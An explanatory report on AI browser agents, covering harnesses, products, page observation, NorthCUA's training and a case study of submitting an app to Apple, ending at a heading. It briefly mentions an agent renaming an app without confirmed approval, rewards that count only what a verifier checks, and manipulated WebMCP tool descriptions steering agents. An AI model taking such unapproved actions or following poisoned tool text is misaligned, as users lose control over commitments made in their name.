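# AI agents that complete multi-step web tasks, and the human oversight they need

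## What is a web agent, and what is a multi-step web workflow?

A web agent is an AI model connected to a browser that it uses to complete tasks for a user. The user describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent chooses and carries out the steps, opening pages, clicking, typing and moving between sites until it finishes or gives up. People use web agents to compare flights, collect invoices, update accounting records and fill in long forms. McNeal (2026) reports in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that a Google executive recently had an agent complete a school-lottery signup for his daughter, a form of more than ten pages.

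The model is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *WARC-Bench* (2025), a set of test tasks for web agents, formally describes what the agent does. At each step, the agent chooses its next action based on the goal, an observation of the current page, a set of possible actions and a history of its earlier observations and decisions. The page then changes and the agent chooses again, until it judges the task complete or impossible. Nobody fixes the sequence of actions beforehand, so two runs of the same request can involve different steps.

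*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) reserves the term "web agent" for systems that can operate a page, for instance by clicking and scrolling. A chatbot that only reads pages to look up tomorrow's weather does not meet this definition.

### The model, the harness and the browser

An LLM on its own produces only text, so it cannot press a button. The harness is the software around the model that shows it the page, executes its actions, keeps its memory and enforces limits. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes one common arrangement, in which the harness numbers each element of the page, the model outputs something like "click [1582]", and the harness performs the click.

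*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes a stricter test, with four conditions that software must meet while the task is running:

- a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation
- an interface through which the model can perceive and change its surroundings
- management of what enters and leaves the model's context window, the limited stretch of text it can work with at one time
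- control mechanisms, such as limits and verification

The condition about timing excludes what researchers call an "evaluation harness", which only scores an agent's work afterwards.

There is less agreement on how far a harness should interfere with the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a harness that leaves all reasoning to the model and does not second-guess it. At least one major product works differently. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a browser extension in which a separate check compares certain actions with the user's original request and blocks any that do not match. The four-part definition, which includes controls, fits that product better.

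A sandbox determines what an agent can do at all, while permissions determine which of those actions it may take without asking. The two are easy to confuse, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that either can fail without the other failing. For example, an agent confined to a remote browser, with no access to the user's files, can still order the wrong sofa if its permissions are too loose.

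Developers can improve an agent's performance by changing only the harness, as *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) explains. A success rate therefore describes the model and the harness together.

The harness can keep a trace, which is a record of what the agent saw, decided and did during a task. Anyone investigating why a form contains a wrong answer needs this record, but it can be incomplete. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product the company has since retired, gives two examples. The product took no screenshots while the user was controlling the browser, which protected passwords but left those minutes out of the visual record. The compliance logs available to business customers included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions.

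The third part is the browser, where the main practical question is whose logins the agent can use. Some companies build the agent into their own browser, and others attach it to an ordinary one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each sell more than one arrangement. The table draws on OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, and on Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* and its page on its extension.

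| Product | Where the browser runs | Logins available to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | On a remote computer | Separate sessions; the user signs in to each site |
| ChatGPT desktop app, built-in browser | Inside the app | Separate sessions; the user signs in there |
| OpenAI's Chrome extension | In the user's own Chrome | Those already active in Chrome |
| Claude in Chrome | In the user's own Chrome | Those already active in Chrome |
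| Claude Cowork, built-in browser | Inside the app | Separate sessions; the user can bring logins over site by site |

An agent in the user's own Chrome can work in any account that is already open. This is convenient for updating a customer database but risky if a bank account is open in another tab. Anthropic's built-in browser leaves out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless the user chooses to include them.

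### Chatbots, scripts and APIs

A single product can now include both a chatbot and a web agent. ChatGPT has a Chat tab and a Work tab, and OpenAI advises customers to use Chat for answers and Work for tasks with a clear outcome. In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, the developer Willison (2026) found that advice almost useless because he had been using Chat for such tasks for years. Among the features he found only in Work was a full Chrome browser that can load websites, fill out forms and run code on the pages. Both tabs offered versions of GPT-5.6 at the time, so they differed mostly in what OpenAI had connected to the model.

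A fixed automation script also operates a browser, often through the same browser automation frameworks that many web agents use, such as Playwright and Selenium. A programmer writes every command in the script in advance, so it does the same thing each time. It costs little to run but tends to stop when a site renames a button. An agent can look at the changed page and find another way to continue.

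That flexibility means the agent makes decisions that a script would have left to a person. *Submit Your iOS App to the App Store With ChatGPT Work*, from the AI tutorial publisher The Rundown University, describes a small example. The publisher was using Codex, an OpenAI agent, to prepare an iPhone app called OurDays for Apple's App Store, but other developers had already taken several of the possible names. A typical script would have stopped with an error, but Codex changed the app's identity to "OurDays Planner" and completed the upload. This happened in Apple's developer software, not on a web page, but the same thing can happen in any form with a name field.

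An API (application programming interface) is a site's interface for software. A program sends a request in a fixed format, say for all invoices from May, and receives data in a fixed format, so it doesn't have to interpret a page. An API is usually the better option when it covers the task. *WALT* (2025) describes actions on the page as potentially inefficient and brittle, and OpenAI tells users to prefer a connected app or plugin when one supports the task directly. But Anthropic lists internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals among the tools that do not connect to Claude, so Claude has to use those through the browser.

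*CI4A* (2026) observes that companies build pages for people and APIs for developers, so neither route was designed for agents. A proposed web standard, WebMCP, would add a third route by letting websites offer tools directly to agents. An agent could then call a function such as "update cart" instead of looking for the button. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes an early version. The tools work on the page the user has open, in the user's signed-in session, and each website decides which ones to provide. If a site provides none, the agent clicks and types instead.

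### What makes a workflow multi-step

In a multi-step web workflow, an early entry limits or changes what comes later. This dependence between pages matters more than the number of pages, so ten pages of unrelated questions amount to ten short tasks.

Submitting an app is one example. App Store Connect, the Apple website where developers manage their listings, must have a record for the app before anyone can upload it, and the upload must be there before the developer can select it for review. When Codex changed the name of OurDays, the change affected several places at once. The Rundown University advises rechecking the app name, the bundle ID (the app's unique identifier), the store record, the version and the build number after any such change. An agent that has lost track of the new name by the time it reaches the listing can fill in every field and still leave the submission inconsistent.

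Most workflows of this kind require a login, and many attempts stop at that step. Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, could not get the feature to work in Safari on his Mac. On his iPhone, a site with a simple username and password caused no difficulty. Apple's dashboard for affiliate links presented a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out, so Voorhees had to operate the browser himself for that step, which is called a takeover. The agent then fetched and analysed the data he wanted. This was one reviewer's experience the day after the feature's launch, so it is weak evidence of how often logins fail today, but this kind of obstacle is typical.

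Conditional fields apply only because of an earlier answer. A developer who charges for an app must first accept Apple's Paid Apps Agreement, and one whose app contains other people's material must confirm the right to use it. Some requirements appear only when the user tries to move on. In the OurDays test, the listing looked ready until a click on "Add for Review" revealed two missing sections, Age Rating and Content Rights. Hidden content is difficult for agents in general. *CI4A* notes that they cannot directly perceive collapsed panels or material that a page has not loaded yet, and have to explore to find it.

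Finally, many workflows end in an action that commits the user. For OurDays, that was pressing the "Submit for Review" button. Until then, the developer could still correct any of the earlier steps. Pressing it sent the app to Apple's queue, along with the developer's answers about age rating and content rights. The app was not yet on sale because Apple still had to review it, so an agent that reports "app published" at this point has misread the result.

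### Reading, changing and committing

Some tasks, such as tracking a package or comparing electricity plans, only gather information. They don't change the user's account, and the worst direct outcome is usually a wrong answer that the user can check. Other tasks change something on the site, such as a record, a setting, or an order. With WebMCP, users of ChatGPT's desktop app can see whether a site's tools read information or make changes.

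A consequential action is a change that is hard or impossible to reverse, such as paying, publishing, deleting or submitting. If an agent types the wrong description into an unsubmitted listing, the mistake is reversible because someone can retype it.

Companies define consequential actions somewhat differently. OpenAI designs its cloud browser to ask for confirmation before actions that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. Anthropic uses "consequential" more broadly, for submitting a form, sending a message or downloading a file. If the user has switched on automatic approval, software reviews those actions, but Claude still asks the user before certain irreversible or costly ones, such as making a purchase or sharing personal data. Submitting an app to Apple fits both of Anthropic's descriptions fairly well, because it is a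 form submission and is awkward to take back. With automatic approval on, whether Claude asks first depends on how the system classifies the submit button.

The effect of clicking a button can also depend on an earlier setting. App Store Connect lets a developer choose whether an approved app goes on sale automatically or waits for a manual release. The Rundown University chose automatic release for OurDays. With that setting, "Submit for Review" is the developer's last decision before the public can buy the app, whereas manual release leaves the developer to decide when the approved app goes on sale. An agent that switches the setting to automatic while filling in a form therefore makes a click several screens later more consequential, even though the setting is easy to change back.

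### The products, from late 2024 to late 2026

Google DeepMind released Project Mariner in December 2024 as a research prototype, a Chrome extension that relied on screenshots and visual recognition. By May 2025 Google was offering it to US subscribers of its AI Ultra plan. OpenAI's Operator, which had its own website, followed in 2025. In July 2025 the AI search company Perplexity launched Comet, a complete browser with an agent inside, and in October OpenAI launched a similar browser, ChatGPT Atlas, for Mac computers only. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, described the browser's agent mode as an early experience that "may make mistakes on complex workflows".

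Three of those four are no longer available. Google discontinued Mariner in May 2026 and moved many of its features into other Gemini products, according to Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026). OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it later replaced with ChatGPT Work. Atlas stopped working on August 9, 2026. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed Atlas users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) called the move a reshuffle more than a retreat, since the desktop app gained a built-in browser and OpenAI added another in the cloud. Comet is still available, and Iqbal listed it in October 2026 beside Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome. Studies of Operator or Atlas therefore measured products that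 nobody can use any more.

The replacements are mostly built into software that people already have. Google added an agent called auto browse to Chrome in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). By August, US subscribers to the AI Pro and Ultra plans could also use it on Android phones, according to Google's *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026). Anthropic sells Claude in Chrome on all its paid plans and added the separate built-in browser in August. OpenAI's cloud browser comes with every paid ChatGPT plan except Go, the cheapest. On December 3, 2026, Google extended auto browse to its cheaper AI Plus plan, but only in the United States and India. Google sells that plan in more than 160 countries and territories.

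## How does an agent read a web page and act on it?

Most web agents, whichever product they come in, repeat the same short loop, in which the harness does everything except choose the action. In outline:

```
history = []
page = capture(browser)
repeat until the step limit:
    action = model(goal, page, history)
    if action is "finish":
        return the model's report to the user
    result = execute(action, browser)
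    add action and result to history
    page = capture(browser)
```

Suppose an agent is entering a support address for OurDays Planner on an imaginary listing form that accepts only full web addresses. The harness might present the empty field to the model as one line of text, `[41] textbox 'Support URL' required`, where 41 is the element's label. The run could then go like this:

1. The model outputs `fill('41', 'ourdays.example/help')`. The harness types the text, and the next capture shows the field with its new value.
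2. The model outputs `click('57')`, the Save button. The browser reports no error, because the button exists and the click landed. But the site has rejected the address, and the new capture has an extra line: `[63] alert 'Enter a full address starting with https://'`.
3. The model reads the alert and fills field 41 again, this time with the full address.
4. The model clicks Save. The alert disappears and the page shows "Saved".

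The agent's recovery depends on the harness capturing the page after the first Save and including the alert in that capture. A harness that treated a successful click as a successful save, or left the alert out of its capture, would have gone on to the next field.

NorthCUA, a family of open models with its own harness that a Shanghai company released in November 2026, made a similar recovery in a recorded test. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, in which the agent had to find a shop's best-selling brand in the first quarter of 2022. It tried to set a report's period to "Quarter", which the menu did not offer, and the action timed out. The agent opened the menu, found only Day, Month and Year, chose Month and entered January 1 and March 31 as the limits. It gave the correct brand at its thirteenth decision. The browser raised an error in this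 test, but in the support-address example every action succeeded, which makes the problem easier to miss.

### What the model sees

The browser keeps a live, structured record of a page's elements, called the Document Object Model (DOM). The DOM holds information that a screenshot does not. *VACP* (2026) gives exact values, precise positions and descriptions for assistive software as examples. The harness can convert the DOM to HTML, the markup language of web pages, and give that to the model.

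The drawback of HTML is its length. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single page runs from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments models process) on WorkArena, a set of test tasks on the business platform ServiceNow. Developers therefore trim the HTML. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) describes several methods, including rules that delete script tags, scoring that ranks elements by relevance to the task, and a separate model that picks out the lines to keep. Even the full DOM can leave out what a person would notice first. For example, it records that a page contains an image but not what the image shows.

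Browsers also produce a shorter record, the accessibility tree, for screen readers and similar tools. It lists elements by role and name, as in the `[41] textbox` line above. In an example from *TimeWarp* (2026), the HTML `<a bid="7" href="/" visible="">HomePage</a>` becomes `[7] link 'HomePage', clickable, visible`.

The harness determines which parts of the page the tree keeps. *Region4Web* (2026) notes that BrowserGym, a common research tool, removes unnamed containers, which turns grouped items into a flat list. On a form with separate billing and delivery sections, the model might then see two fields called "Postcode" with nothing to tell them apart. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) used a rich and a simple version of the tree. The simple version saves space but drops attributes such as "required", which an agent needs when filling in forms.

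A screenshot keeps the layout and colours, and it can include controls that the tree misses, as *WebCanvas* (2024) observed. Because screenshots are available for any program with a screen, *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for desktop, mobile and web software, uses them alone in its main tests. But a screenshot usually covers only the visible part of the page. An agent that relies on vision may have to scroll to reach a button further down, while one that reads the tree may already have that button in its list, according to *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026). Models also have trouble interpreting images. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) tested agents making documents and slides and found more failures on steps that needed visual or spatial understanding.

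Many harnesses combine formats. NorthCUA's web agent, for example, gets a screenshot and information from the DOM. Enomoto and colleagues ran 15 model configurations on 330 WorkArena tasks and found that whether more information helps depends on the model. The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of these configurations completed with each format.

| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
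|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 45.0 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7 | 38.8 | no image input |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4 | 27.6 | no image input |

The stronger models performed better with HTML even though it was more than eight times as long. The HTML in this test included styling information about which elements lay on top of others, and the researchers suspect the stronger models used it to avoid clicking covered buttons. gpt-oss-20b tried to use elements that did not exist more often when it was given the longer input.

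On form tasks, however, 13 of the 15 configurations did worse with HTML than with the tree, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. With HTML, GPT-5.1 at high effort completed about six fewer of the 50 form tasks, and its overall gain came mostly from filtering and sorting lists and reading charts. The tree, which is shorter, may therefore be the better choice for a job like an app listing, even with a strong model. This evidence comes from one business platform, though, and from models that newer ones have overtaken.

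### How a choice becomes a click

Grounding means matching an intended action, such as "press Save", to the right element or position on the page. NorthCUA's web agent can do this in three ways.

| Way of acting | What the model specifies | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Element reference | The label of an element, such as 57 | The page has changed and the label is out of date, or another element covers the target |
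| Screen coordinates | A point in the visible part of the page | The page has moved since the screenshot, or the point falls just outside a small button |
| Keyboard | A key to press or text to type | The input goes to whichever element currently has the focus |

Software can check an element reference before acting on it. The errors that Enomoto and colleagues recorded included references to missing, hidden or disabled elements and to missing menu options. Each produced an error message, so the agent could try something else. A click on the wrong coordinates usually produces no error message, because it lands on whatever is at that point.

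An agent still needs coordinates for controls that have no usable entry in the tree, such as parts of a map or a drawing. NorthCUA's training data puts every position on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so that the same numbers work on any screen. A point at (x, y) in an image of width W and height H becomes (1000x/W, 1000y/H), so the centre of a 1,536 by 1,024 screenshot, (768, 512), becomes (500, 500). The models were worse at recognising that a requested control was missing than at finding a visible one. This is a problem in practice because an agent that always produces a coordinate will click something even when the control isn't there.

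Many steps only require choosing between controls already on the page, which a model can do without writing text. Zhang and colleagues built a variant called NorthCUA-Ultrafast, which adds a small component that scores the available choices directly. The full model still writes any text, such as a search query. Average time on a selected set of 320 tasks fell from 617 to 267 seconds, while the completion rate on the whole benchmark dropped by 3.6 percentage points.

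### Remembering a long task

A model has no memory of earlier steps beyond what the harness includes in its next input. Including everything soon becomes expensive. When Enomoto and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the previous nine pages as well as the current one, its success rate on WorkArena rose from 55.8% to 58.8%, but the average input grew from 6,720 to 39,011 tokens. When they included only the changes between pages, the success rate was also 58.8%, and the average input was 13,670 tokens.

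NorthCUA's harness uses recent screenshots, summaries and notes. The older screenshots are marked to show where the agent clicked, dragged or typed, and the latest one has no marks. When the written history gets too long, a model condenses it into a summary of the goal, constraints, finished and failed work, and what remains. The harness keeps old coordinates and element labels out of the summary because they may now point to something else.

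The summary instructions also distinguish an action from its observed effect. An export command is evidence that the agent tried to export a file, but only a saved file shows that it worked. Similarly, a click on "Submit for Review" does not establish that Apple has received the app submission.

The agent can also write notes to itself. In one of the report's examples, it finds the total of overdue invoices in a workbook and stores the figure for a document it will write later. A new note can replace an outdated one, so a note would be a good place to record an app's new name. A summary or note can still omit something important. The harness keeps the full trace separately, so an investigator can compare what happened with the model's input at each decision.

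Another way to save space is to look at the page less often. Gaur and Lane (2026), in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, object that agents routinely reread 20,000 to 80,000 tokens to decide on something as simple as typing an email address. They propose that a separate model call should read the page and return only the relevant elements. The main model would plan several actions from that list, and the harness would order a new reading only after one of four events:

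- the browser moves to a new address
- a new interactive element appears, such as a menu or a dialog box
- an action fails
- the page changes for a reason unrelated to the agent, as when a cookie banner appears

Gaur and Lane did no experiments, and they acknowledge gaps in their design. It can miss a validation message that appears inside an existing element. If the imaginary listing form had put "Enter a full address" into a blank line already under the field, none of the four events would have occurred and the agent would have carried on. The design would also miss the error if the agent chose "Software" from a menu when the task called for "Hardware", because the page accepts both.

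NorthCUA is more cautious and attaches a fresh view of the page to the result of each action that changes something. Its model can still request several actions in one response, which the harness performs in order, so the model has to choose the later ones by predicting what the page will look like. That seems reasonable for typing a name and then an address, but after pressing Save it is probably worth looking at the page again.

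### How NorthCUA learned to use a computer

Zhang and colleagues started from versions of Qwen3.5, a general model from Alibaba, with 9, 35 and 397 billion parameters. They trained these in three stages, moving from copying recorded work to learning from the models' own attempts.

In the first stage, NorthCUA learned from more than 100,000 recorded attempts at tasks, with over four million steps in total. Agents working in the harness produced these demonstrations, on tasks largely built by other software. For example, given a spreadsheet with a Status column, a language model writes a request to show only the pending records. An AI evaluator checked each attempt and its result, and the researchers kept the attempts that completed the task. NorthCUA learned to predict the recorded response at each step, including the reasoning and the action. It learned where to click from about 40,000 separate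 examples, each with a screenshot and a description of a control.

About 3,000 longer demonstrations followed, averaging roughly 100 steps each. A program had to confirm the final result of every one. Some tasks were too hard for ordinary attempts, so the researchers saved the agent's progress at checked milestones and let new attempts continue from there. They also turned lessons from failed attempts into written instructions. In one case, the agent built a sales dashboard with the wrong chart colours. The revised instructions named the exact settings to use, and a fresh attempt passed all 26 checks.

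The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks itself and training favours the choices that led to better results. Training drew on about 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks. The model attempted each task several times from the same starting point, a verifier scored the final state of each attempt, and the training method compared the attempts.

In one recorded group of eight attempts, five succeeded and three failed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average was 0.625. Before any scaling, a successful attempt was 0.375 above average and a failed one 0.625 below. Training made the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight had succeeded or all eight had failed, the rewards would not have differed and the agent would have had nothing to learn from, so the researchers chose tasks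 on which at least five trial attempts had given mixed results.

The task in that group was to change a view in the email program Thunderbird, hide its "Get Messages" button and close the program. One attempt hid the whole header that contained the button, while another hid only the button. The verifier checked the saved setting for that button, so it rejected the first attempt and accepted the second. A cruder check of whether the button was still visible would have rewarded both.

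The weak point of training on outcomes is that the reward covers only what the verifier checks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and test new verifiers on deliberately incomplete or wrong results before using them. Success on web tasks rose after each of the last two stages for all three model sizes, so the method does work. But the reward they describe is for finishing the task, with no separate credit for stopping to ask permission. They leave that to deployment, where they recommend confirmation before consequential actions.

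### Typed actions instead of clicks

This kind of training makes models better at clicking, but Jiang, Xi and colleagues argued in *Position* (February 2026) that clicking itself is the problem. The same click can open a calendar or buy a ticket, depending on the page. An agent has to perform dozens of these actions, inspect the page after each one and keep track of its goal throughout. Small errors accumulate, and another user's agent has to work out the same steps again.

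They point to a leading agent from IBM that completed 61.7% of tasks on WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites, but only 35.4% of those that involved more than one site. NorthCUA's largest model later completed 76.3% of the single-site tasks in a revised version of the benchmark and 17 of the 48 cross-site tasks, also 35.4%. The versions differ and 48 tasks is a small number, but the result fits their argument that better models have not solved long, connected work.

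Their alternative is a typed action they call a web verb, a named operation with defined inputs and outputs. For example, `get_direction(source, destination)` returns a travel time, a distance and a route. A script opens Google Maps, fills in the two places, selects driving and reads the result. A verb can also use a site's API, if there is one, and the agent calls the verb in the same way. Verbs can include checks that run before and after the action. A verb for setting a support address could reject one without "https://" before filling in the form.

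The agent then combines these operations into a short program. In one example, a traveller wants hotels in Anchorage ranked by their total distance from a selection of museums. The program loops through every hotel and museum, adds up the distances and sorts the hotels. A browser agent given the same request instead measured the length of one continuous route through the museums, which was not the total the traveller wanted. In another example, a browser agent had $1,000 to furnish a flat. It picked items one at a time until it went over budget, then stopped with some categories still empty.

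Jiang and colleagues wrote verbs for more than ten sites and report that all of their more than 100 test tasks succeeded. This shows that the idea can work, but it is hard to know how much better it is than clicking, because they built both the verbs and the tasks and describe only two comparisons with a browser agent. In both, the browser agent made planning errors that it might have avoided without verbs if it could have written its own code for sums and sorting.

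Some of the fragility also moves into the scripts. The sample script for Google Maps finds the travel time by looking for a page element with the class name "Fk3sm", and a routine redesign could break it. Jiang and colleagues accept that today's browser automation is not good enough, but they argue that one maintainer can repair a verb for everybody. They also suggest a new HTML attribute to mark elements whose identifiers a site promises not to change.

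They answer the objection that nobody could write verbs for the whole web by arguing that many unusual requests break down into common operations, such as searching or adding to a cart. They also expect outside developers to write verbs where site owners do not. Relying on outside developers is plausible for directions and product searches. It is riskier for a verb that submits a legal declaration, because a small mistake in the script could affect everyone who uses it.

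### APIs, the Model Context Protocol and the remaining clicks

Typed actions resemble the tools that agents already use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. It lets an agent find a service's tools, see what inputs they need and call them. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) places MCP closer to an API than to working through a page. But MCP only standardises how an agent calls a tool, not what the tool does. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes Playwright MCP, whose tools operate a browser, so an agent can use MCP and still click through a site. WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets pages offer their own tools, is closer to what Jiang and colleagues want, although *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) shows that manipulated tool names and descriptions can steer an agent's plans.

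A list of tools helps an agent only if it includes the tool the task needs. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of agent on 729 tasks across three business platforms. One kind had ready-made MCP tools, one used a browser, and one wrote its own code to call APIs. With GPT-5.4, the MCP agents completed 38.8% of tasks, the browser agents 73.4% and the code-writing agents 73.5%. Across the four models tested, the browser agents did about as well overall as the code-writing agents but cost roughly two to eight times as much per task.

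For example, when asked to order an iPad Pro, the MCP agent found the product but had no tool for ordering, so it created a support ticket instead. The browser agent reached the right page but had trouble with the page's nested frames and never completed the order. The code-writing agent made several faulty requests, corrected them and placed the order.

On ServiceNow, the MCP agents had 83 tools but completed fewer than one task in five. They came closest to matching the other agents on a platform that offered seven general-purpose tools for creating, reading and changing records. Bechard and colleagues used publicly available tool sets without improving them, so the result reflects those sets more than MCP itself. But designers of web verbs could also easily end up with many narrow operations and lack the one a task requires.

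All three platforms in that study had extensive APIs, but many websites do not, or offer them for only part of a job. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a travel site that provides flights and prices through an API but handles seat selection and refunds on its pages. Cancelling a subscription may require signing in, clicking through several screens of offers to stay and pressing a final confirmation button. Some APIs also require a registered application or impose strict quotas.

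Bechard and colleagues favour APIs but keep the browser as a fallback for tasks that can only be done on a web page. This divides the work somewhat awkwardly, because public APIs often cover only searches and lookups, which are easy to repeat. The agent then has to click through the steps that complete a task, where an error is more likely to harm the user.

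## What happens when an agent submits an app to a store?

Submitting an app to Apple involves an API for some steps, a website for others, and several answers that only the developer can give. The Rundown University documented the submission of one app, OurDays, in two guides. *Build, Test, and Publish an iOS App Without Leaving Codex* covers the preparation, and the ChatGPT Work guide introduced earlier covers the upload, the listing and the submission. Both are tutorials about a run that worked, so they show how a person and an agent divided the job once, but not how often it goes well.

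### Preparing the app and its listing

The publisher first asked Codex to scan the project without changing anything and report what it had verified, what was missing or uncertain, what it could safely do itself, and what the developer had to do. In a shorter prompt, the publisher asked Codex to interview the developer one question at a time and name the right place for each action. Apple spreads the work across Xcode (its program for building apps), the Apple Developer site and App Store Connect, and a beginner can easily look in the wrong one.

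The developer had to join Apple's Developer Program, which costs $99 a year and can take 48 hours to approve a new member. The Rundown University also tells developers to keep passwords, recovery codes, two-factor codes, certificate secrets and payment details out of Codex, so the developer has to take over from the agent at every login.

A store listing needs public links to a privacy policy and a support page. In the guide, Codex drafts both pages in Notion, an online document service, and the developer publishes them and tests the links while signed out. The policy has to match the app people will download, and it becomes inaccurate if the developer later adds analytics or user accounts without updating the policy.

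Codex then ran OurDays in a simulator to prepare the listing. Its instructions were to produce six to ten screenshots with safe demo data, a description, a subtitle and keywords, and to stop before uploading anything. The developer had to check the screenshots at full size, because a real name or a notification can easily appear in a corner.

### Creating the record and uploading the build

In the OurDays test, Xcode offered to create the store record from the app's name, bundle ID, main language and SKU, the developer's own product code. Codex packaged the app into a build and opened Xcode's list of archives. According to the guide, the developer then chooses the distribution options and keeps Xcode visible to approve system prompts.

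Codex renamed the app at this stage because several names were taken. The prompt included an instruction to stop if any decision about identity, signing, version or upload needed the developer's approval. The Rundown University does not report whether Codex stopped to ask. If it didn't, it may still have followed the instruction, because the wording let Codex judge which decisions needed approval. An instruction to stop if the name was taken would have been safer.

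### Filling in the listing

For the web form, the developer opened the browser panel inside Codex, signed in to App Store Connect and selected version 1.0. Codex filled in the description, keywords and support address and uploaded the screenshots. The prompt for this step was more precise and told Codex to ask before changing the price, the release setting, the review answers or any private contact information, so Codex did not have to decide which fields were sensitive.

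The publisher also tried general computer use, in which an agent operates the whole desktop instead of one browser, and found that it "wandered". Using the signed-in browser was much faster, although the guide gives no times. One likely reason is that a desktop agent can stray into more windows. The developer still had to check every entry for text that was too long or did not match the app.

### Setting the price and submitting

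The publisher chose a US base price of $2.99 and also advises developers to confirm the app's tax category. Apple's API documentation page *Apps* describes prices that Apple calculates automatically from a base territory, so one mistyped number can affect many countries.

The guide leaves it to the developer to enter private contact details for Apple's reviewers. Its steps also include answering the age-rating questions based on the app's actual content, confirming any rights to other people's material, and checking the selected build and release setting one last time. The publisher filled in Age Rating and Content Rights, the two sections that App Store Connect had reported as missing, and then submitted the app.

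The form's check was useful, but it only detected blanks. If Codex had filled both sections with wrong answers, App Store Connect would probably have accepted them.

The guide also leaves out the App Privacy questionnaire, where developers declare what data an app collects. Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* says new apps and updates need this information, so someone presumably completed it. For later releases, the publisher suggests a prompt telling Codex to prepare everything, return a checklist and stop before pressing either of the final buttons.

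### Descriptions and attestations

Most of what Codex entered was descriptive text, which it could draft from the app and the developer could judge by reading. The two sections it left blank were attestations, in which the developer confirms to Apple that a fact is true or that they hold a right. An attestation can be false even when it is complete and well written, so reading it is not enough to check it.

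The developer is bound by an app submission even when an agent makes it. Under a licence clause reproduced by Law Insider, anyone who submits an app represents and warrants that it meets Apple's requirements. Apple's developer licence also makes members fully responsible for all activity through their accounts.

The table extends the division of work in the OurDays prompts to fields that the guide treats briefly or omits.

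| Field | Where the answer comes from | What a wrong answer costs | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| App name | The developer's choice among free names | A public name the developer did not choose | The developer; the agent can suggest names |
| Description, subtitle, keywords | The working app | A misleading listing, easy to fix before submission | The agent drafts, the developer reads |
| Screenshots | The app running with demo data | Private details on a public page | The agent takes them, the developer checks |
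| Bundle ID, version, build number | The Xcode project | A failed upload, or the wrong build in review | The agent copies, the developer confirms |
| Policy and support addresses | Published web pages | A dead link, or a policy that misdescribes the app | The agent drafts and tests, the developer approves |
| Price and tax category | A business decision | The wrong price or tax treatment | The developer |
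| Release setting | The launch plan | An approved app on sale too early | The developer |
| Review contact | The developer's private details | A blocked submission, or questions that reach nobody | The developer |
| Age rating (attestation) | The app's features, compared with Apple's definitions | An unsuitable audience, or needless limits on the app | The developer, using a list of features from the agent |
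| Content rights (attestation) | Licences and contracts | A false claim to somebody else's work | The developer |
| App privacy (attestation) | What the app, its servers and outside code collect | A false public label, or a rejected build | The developer, using a list of data flows from the agent |

In July 2026, Apple added a question to the age-rating form about whether an app has social media capabilities. *The App Store's Social Media Checkbox and What It Costs*, a developer's analysis, found that Apple's definitions differ. Apple's help page requires a feed or similar tool that visibly spreads users' content to many people, while the July announcement omits the part about many people. For an app near the boundary, an agent's answer could depend on which page it read.

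Answering yes sets a minimum rating of 13+, according to PPC Land's *Apple forces 13 rating on apps with social feeds from September*. It also adds a label to the product page and puts the app in a category for which parents can set time limits.

An agent can help with the evidence by searching the app's code. The *Checkbox* analysis covered eight of the developer's own projects, with 491 code files, and found no feature that moved content from one person to another. One app's "shared" shopping list was shared only between one person's devices. An agent working from the listing text could easily misread "shared", and a search of the code would correct the mistake.

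Other parts of the question are harder to check in code. Apple offers a separate option for apps that switch off social features for children under 13. One condition is that the app delivers only age-appropriate content. Apple publishes no test for this, so someone has to judge whether the app meets the condition and be prepared to defend that judgment.

Privacy answers have a similar problem, because Apple wants them to cover outside companies whose code is in the app, and that code may send data to servers the developer has never seen. Mistakes can also be awkward to fix. In Open Radar's *Cannot update "App Privacy" section in App Store Connect after removing NSUserTrackingUsageDescription*, a developer who had removed advertising from an app reported that Apple rejected the new build because it conflicted with the old privacy answers, and that App Store Connect then would not let the developer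 correct those answers.

### What the API covers

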